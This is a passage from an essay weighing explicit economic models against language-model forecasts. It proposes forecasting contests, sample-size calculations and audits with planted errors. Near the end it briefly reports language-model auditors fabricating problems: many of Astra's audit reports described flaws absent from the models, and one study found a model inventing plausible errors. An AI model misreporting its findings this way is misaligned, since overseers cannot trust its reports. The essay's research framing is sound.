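However, the bidders were simulated too, so the fitted causal model described how language models behave in an auction. Its parameters would be wrong for people if the simulated bidders were unrealistic. If the regulator's staff used this method to estimate k, the effect of announcing a withdrawal limit, they would get a readable summary of the language model's assumptions about depositors.

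Real behavioural data avoid that problem. In 2025, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model to write and revise short programs that predict choices in simple learning tasks. They kept the programs that best fitted data from humans, rats and fruit flies, and these predicted choices better than leading models written by hand by scientists. Researchers can read the programs and test each part.

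Theory prompts are also becoming quicker to prepare. Manning and Horton link to a notebook in which a language model reads five well-known papers in behavioural economics and generates ten agents from each. The notebook took 15 minutes to write. Researchers still have to choose the papers and test the agents.

If this work continues to improve, explicit models could remain useful while much of the work of writing them no longer requires people. That would fit Sutton's advice to build in only methods of discovery. The regulator's staff could then ask for 100 models of depositors over a weekend, some that include social media and others that include paydays or rival banks. If the forecasts ranged from 10 to 60 percent withdrawing, the staff would know that the choice of equations mattered as much as the value of k. The audit of CovidSim varied the parameters but could not explore other structures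 in this way.

However, a hundred models generated by one language model may all leave out the same thing. Someone also has to defend the chosen model in a safety case. An equation written by a machine is as easy to inspect as one written by an economist, but it has no human author who can explain why it includes one cause and omits another.

### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

A defender of the bitter lesson can reply that hybrids help only because current language models are weak. This reply could apply to Manning and Horton's games, because they used only GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. A newer model might consider different depths of reasoning without being told to. Vivalt's results show that newer models forecast the effects of interventions fairly well without a theory in the prompt. A researcher could also ask a newer model to forecast the distribution of choices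 directly.

But a model that reasons better won't necessarily be better at predicting people who reason only a little. In the original shekel game, the Nash equilibrium has players asking for 15 or 16 shekels half the time, yet only 7 percent of the students did so. As a language model improves at solving the game, it could predict the students' choices less accurately unless it also improves at recognising how people depart from the solution. The theory prompt supplies this information by specifying a mixture of players who stop reasoning after different numbers of steps.

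In the few comparisons of weaker and stronger models, the value of structure doesn't decline steadily as models get stronger. In the pension study, the cues clearly helped only the stronger of the two models. In the field-experiment test by Chen and her co-authors, the instruction to name the decisive factors helped GPT-4 Turbo more than it helped the weaker GPT-3.5 or the stronger GPT-4o.

Both results would make sense if weak models can't use the added structure, better ones can, and still better ones do as well without it. Gains would then rise and later fall as models improve, so a comparison of two models could show either trend, depending on which two it used. But this is a conjecture from five models on two different tasks. An instruction to name decisive factors also contains much less structure than an economic theory.

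The bitter-lesson reply is most convincing for published theories. A language model's training text already covers level-based reasoning and household budgets, so a better model may apply them unprompted. The reply is less convincing for facts the model doesn't have, such as this year's minimum pension contribution in a particular province, but supplying those requires only an up-to-date table.

More computation also can't produce more historical data. The American economy adds only four quarters of data a year, so simulated data from a theory may stay useful there for longer.

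Explicit structure may stay useful longest where researchers can collect only a little new human data. The choices of 108 students were enough to set the weights on ten prompts because the theory had already narrowed the possible explanations to a few types of player. Without the theory, a search using the same choices selected a Julius Caesar prompt.

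## What tests would settle the dispute?

The four claims behind calling explicit models obsolete need different tests. Either side could explain away an unwelcome result, so both should agree beforehand on what each result would mean. The table sets out one possible agreement.

| Claim | Test | Result for the claim | Result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit models no longer predict best | A contest to forecast new interventions | The general-purpose model alone has smaller errors than the specialists' models, even far from precedent | The specialists' models have smaller errors, or make fewer very large ones far from precedent |
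| They no longer improve a learned system | One hybrid, repeated with several generations of language model | The gain from structure shrinks to almost nothing | The gain stays about the same |
| Auditors no longer need them | Reviewers look for planted errors in both kinds of model | Reviewers find as many errors in the general-purpose model, as fast and with as few false alarms | Reviewers find clearly fewer, take much longer or raise many more false alarms |
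| Designers no longer need them to limit what a system assumes | Each side states a range of responses in advance | Ranges from the general-purpose model score at least as well | Ranges from explicit models score better |

### A contest on interventions that haven't begun

Old experiments are poor tests for new language models because the results may be in the models' training data. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, notes that newer models train on more recent studies and that some also search the web. Vivalt prompted her models to report any results they could recall. They reported none from the 39 papers she had kept, but they reported results from some papers she had excluded because of earlier disclosures. A result might also influence a model's answers even if the model doesn't report recalling it.

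Each new model leaves fewer clean tests. Vivalt could test GPT-5.1 on 36 papers but could test Astra, whose knowledge ends in April 2026, on only 21. Miller suggests an archive of unpublished studies that have never been on the internet, though the archive would shrink as researchers published the studies.

The safest approach is to collect forecasts before the interventions begin. The results wouldn't exist yet, so they couldn't be in any model's training data, and entrants could search the web as they would in real use. The organisers would publish the questions and scoring rules in advance. The entrants would be a current general-purpose model alone, an explicit model built by specialists, a hybrid of the two and a group of human forecasters, all given the same description of each intervention. The organisers would have to decide how to classify an explicit model written by a language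 model. If such a model won, explicit structure would still be useful, but specialists might no longer be needed to write it by hand.

The organisers should score the size of each predicted effect as well as its direction, since GPT-4 ranked interventions well while roughly doubling their effects. To test the claim about limits, each entrant could also give a range that should contain the outcome 95 percent of the time. A standard score for a range from l to u, where lower is better, is

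$$S=(u-l)+40\times\text{(distance of the outcome outside the range)}$$

The lower score wins. If 32 percent of depositors withdraw, a range of 5 to 30 percent scores 25 for its width plus 40 × 2 for missing by 2 points, which makes 105. The 40 is 2 divided by the 5 percent chance of a miss. A range of 0 to 60 percent scores 60. If 20 percent withdraw, both ranges contain the result and the narrower one wins, 25 to 60. An entrant therefore can't win just by giving very wide ranges.

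Before the results arrive, a panel that hasn't seen the forecasts should group the interventions by how closely they resemble what has been tried before, so that the results don't influence the grouping. One group might contain reassuring emails that researchers have already tested on similar customers, and another might contain permanent versions of measures that have only been temporary. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) reports that language models systematically fail on policy cases with counter-intuitive results. But if researchers choose cases because intuition was wrong, anyone who shares that intuition will do badly on them.

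### How many interventions the contest needs

A simple way to compare two entrants is to count how often each has the smaller error. If they are equally good, each should win about half the time. The number of interventions needed to detect a true win rate of p is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.25}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

The 1.96 keeps the chance of declaring a difference between equal entrants at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real difference. Detecting a win rate of 60 percent requires about 194 interventions, while 70 percent requires only 47 and 55 percent requires about 780. To reach a separate conclusion for each group, the organisers need this many interventions in every group.

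Many results from one study can't replace many interventions. If each study supplies m results whose errors have correlation ρ, then n results are worth n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Astra's 862 questions averaged about 41 per paper. If ρ were 0.3, they would be worth about 66 independent questions.

Vivalt found 21 usable papers from roughly the first six months after Astra's cutoff. At that rate, collecting 194 would take nearly five years, and developers would have replaced the model several times by then. Organisers could move faster by recruiting research teams before their trials finish. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which Vivalt and the economist Stefano DellaVigna helped found, already collects people's forecasts of studies whose results aren't yet known. DellaVigna and Vivalt have analysed human forecasts for 100 projects, so a contest could add the other three entrants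 to an existing system.

Win rates also don't show how large the worst errors are, and large errors were the random forest's main weakness in the lottery experiments. The organisers should therefore decide in advance how large an error must be to count as harmful, and count harmful errors separately. Even if none of 194 forecasts had a harmful error, the true rate of harmful errors could be as high as about 1.5 percent by the 3/n bound.

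### What forecasting tournaments have shown

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about future events. On 5 September 2026, an AI won for the first time the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

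That comparison relied on human forecasts from 2024, adjusted statistically for the questions asked since. The institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. A contest about social interventions needs people and models to forecast the same cases at the same time.

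Metaculus did this in a tournament in spring 2026. On 99 questions, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. The 95 percent interval ran from a human lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. This result establishes neither that people were better nor that the two teams were equal. To show that explicit structure adds nothing, organisers must state in advance how large a difference they would consider negligible, and the whole interval must fall within that limit.

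Success on these questions is weak evidence that AI systems can predict the effects of policy. One Metaculus question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver, which can be answered without estimating the effect of an intervention. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut police funding. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at such questions.

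Even a correct conditional forecast may not give a treatment effect. Regulators announce withdrawal limits in bad weeks, for example, so what happens after a limit may partly reflect the bad week rather than the limit. The contest should therefore use mainly randomised trials. The institute is also using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the effect. This can test how well a model handles causal questions, but not how well it predicts human behaviour.

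Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *No Note Is an Island*, came closer to a policy test. They studied five changes to the rules for crowdsourced fact-checking on Weibo, a Chinese social network, including one that paid users for approved notes. Forecasters predicted whether four measures of activity would rise, fall or stay about the same over two periods after each change, 40 questions in all. Astra was right 66.7 percent of the time, compared with an average of 50 percent for 12 people and between 39 and 53 percent for three other language models.

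All five changes came before Astra's knowledge cutoff, so its training data may have described their consequences. The 40 answers also depend on only five events, and nobody randomised the changes. In a harder task, Fan and colleagues had language models set the parameters of an agent-based simulation with data from the first 10 or 30 days after each change. Its later daily forecasts had average correlations with actual activity of only −0.10 to 0.16. The researchers didn't test the simulation with parameters chosen by specialists, so the fault could lie in the simulation or the parameters.

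### Measuring the gain from structure over time

If Sutton is right, adding structure will help less as general-purpose models improve. Researchers could test this by repeating one hybrid comparison with each new generation of models. Manning and Horton's strategic games would suit this test because theory prompts clearly helped GPT-4o there and most of the possible games are still unused. In each round, researchers would draw new games at random, recruit new players, and have old and new models forecast the same games with and without the theory.

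New games would keep the players' choices out of the models' training data. A later model's training data may still include the theory, or even the paper about the hybrid. If that model applies the theory without being prompted to, this is a legitimate reason for the gain to shrink, because a user no longer has to supply the structure.

A smaller gain could mislead researchers if it had another cause. Prompts written for GPT-4o may work poorly with a later model, so researchers should test both the original prompts and versions tuned to each model. They should also repeat every forecast, since a model's error can change noticeably between identical requests.

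Comparing two generations can't establish a trend. If the measured gains from four models were in random order, they would decline at every step one time in 24, compared with one time in six for three models. Four generations are therefore a reasonable minimum, and researchers need to keep access to the older models. The pension study by Li and colleagues could also serve as a test if researchers adapt it to predict how enrolment changes after a new rule.

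### Publishing some forecasts and withholding others

Researchers can test how people react to predictions by randomising whether they publish a forecast. Language models and explicit models with a term for the reaction would each predict the outcome with and without publication, and would be scored on how accurately they predicted the difference. If language models did as well as the explicit models, people's reactions to forecasts would be no special reason to keep explicit models. Those reactions would be a reason to keep them if language models predicted outcomes well without publication but misjudged the difference.

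*The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) examined 113 works and found only two that directly scored forecasts of how people respond to a system's own action. Both came from research on robots or tutoring, not language models.

A first trial could have groups of ten players hold deposits in an experimental bank and play for real money. Some groups would see a forecast of withdrawals and others would not. Players in a group react to one another, so each group counts as one observation. If the share withdrawing has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between groups, detecting a 10-point effect with 80 percent power requires 63 groups of each kind, or 1,260 players.

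Researchers could then publish forecasts that are unlikely to do harm, such as waiting times at clinics, in randomly chosen towns. People elsewhere might see the forecasts online, which would make the measured reaction too small. Researchers should test forecasts about real banks last, if at all.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Liu and Yang (2026) ran an audit of this kind on medical models in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models, ranging from logistic regressions to neural networks, to predict death or dependency after a stroke, and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients. Others reversed the effect of an established risk factor or added an implausible jump. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, and its prompt didn't mention planted flaws. It could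 query the models but couldn't see inside them.

Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits of the flawed models, and a typical audit took 16 minutes. But Astra audited each model three times and the three audits always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 23 successes in 24 cases. Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 percent failed. Most of the failed reports described real jumps that were too small to count, but 15 percent of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

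A short program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for the three kinds of flaw found all 24. The flaws were also large. For example, a model that underestimated a group's risk would give 27 percent instead of 50 percent. The results suggest that an auditor can find serious errors without readable equations, at least in models with 25 defined inputs, but a prompt to a language model can mention far more than 25 things.

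No published study seems to have compared how well human reviewers find errors in explicit and general-purpose models of social response. Researchers could build one of each to forecast withdrawals, then plant errors that distort the forecasts equally. They would alter an equation in the explicit model. In the language model, they could fine-tune the weights or add a hidden adjustment to the output, as Liu and Yang did. Some errors should be omissions, such as ignoring the effect of seeing other people withdraw.

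The researchers would assign reviewers to the models at random and record how many errors they found, how long they took and how many false alarms they raised. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a similar experiment to test whether an AI auditor helps machine-learning researchers find errors planted in research papers. Each paper has 25 planted errors, rated easy, medium or hard to find. Counting false alarms is essential if reviewers use AI. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) found that a language model invented plausible errors when it had too many documents to check.

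How a model is displayed can also change the result. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments on apartment prices, the clear model's disadvantage essentially disappeared when a note identified the unusual apartments. An audit that compared only one display of each model might therefore measure the quality of the display.

### Testing rare and harmful interventions

Researchers should not cause a bank run to test forecasts, and real withdrawal limits are too rare to supply 194 cases. Arguments about rare interventions must therefore rest partly on evidence about each step from the intervention to the outcome. For a withdrawal limit, researchers could test whether people take it as bad news, whether they warn others, and whether they copy what others do. They could give volunteers these choices in experimental banks with small stakes.

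The steps may combine differently in a real panic, so defenders of an explicit model must show that it omits no important step, and defenders of a language model must show that its forecasts change as people's behaviour does when researchers alter one step at a time. Either way, a regulator can't assess the argument until someone writes down the causes and how they fit together. Explicit structure therefore still has a role as evidence, even if the language model forecasts better.

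Organisers could also collect sealed forecasts for crises that haven't happened and update them every year. If a government then limited bank withdrawals, they could compare the public's response with forecasts made beforehand, without having caused any harm. The forecasts would have to stay secret because publishing them might frighten depositors.

Trials with smaller risks still raise ethical problems. Publishing a forecast that researchers believe is false deceives people, and a panic at one bank can hurt customers of other banks who never agreed to take part. Randomly deciding whether to publish a forecast is easier to justify when nobody knows whether publishing helps, the possible losses are small and the researchers have agreed when to stop the trial.

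The forecasting contest could be fairly cheap because it would use trials that others already pay for. Its main expense would be specialist labour. If each explicit model took one specialist a month, 194 models would take about 16 years of work. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) offers a way to judge when a separate model is worth building. It estimates that a purpose-built model needs data on about 20 people to predict hourly wages as well as a language model does, and about 600 to do so for home ownership. For ordinary interventions such as emails, explicit models could fall out of use because of their cost, even if they remained slightly more accurate.
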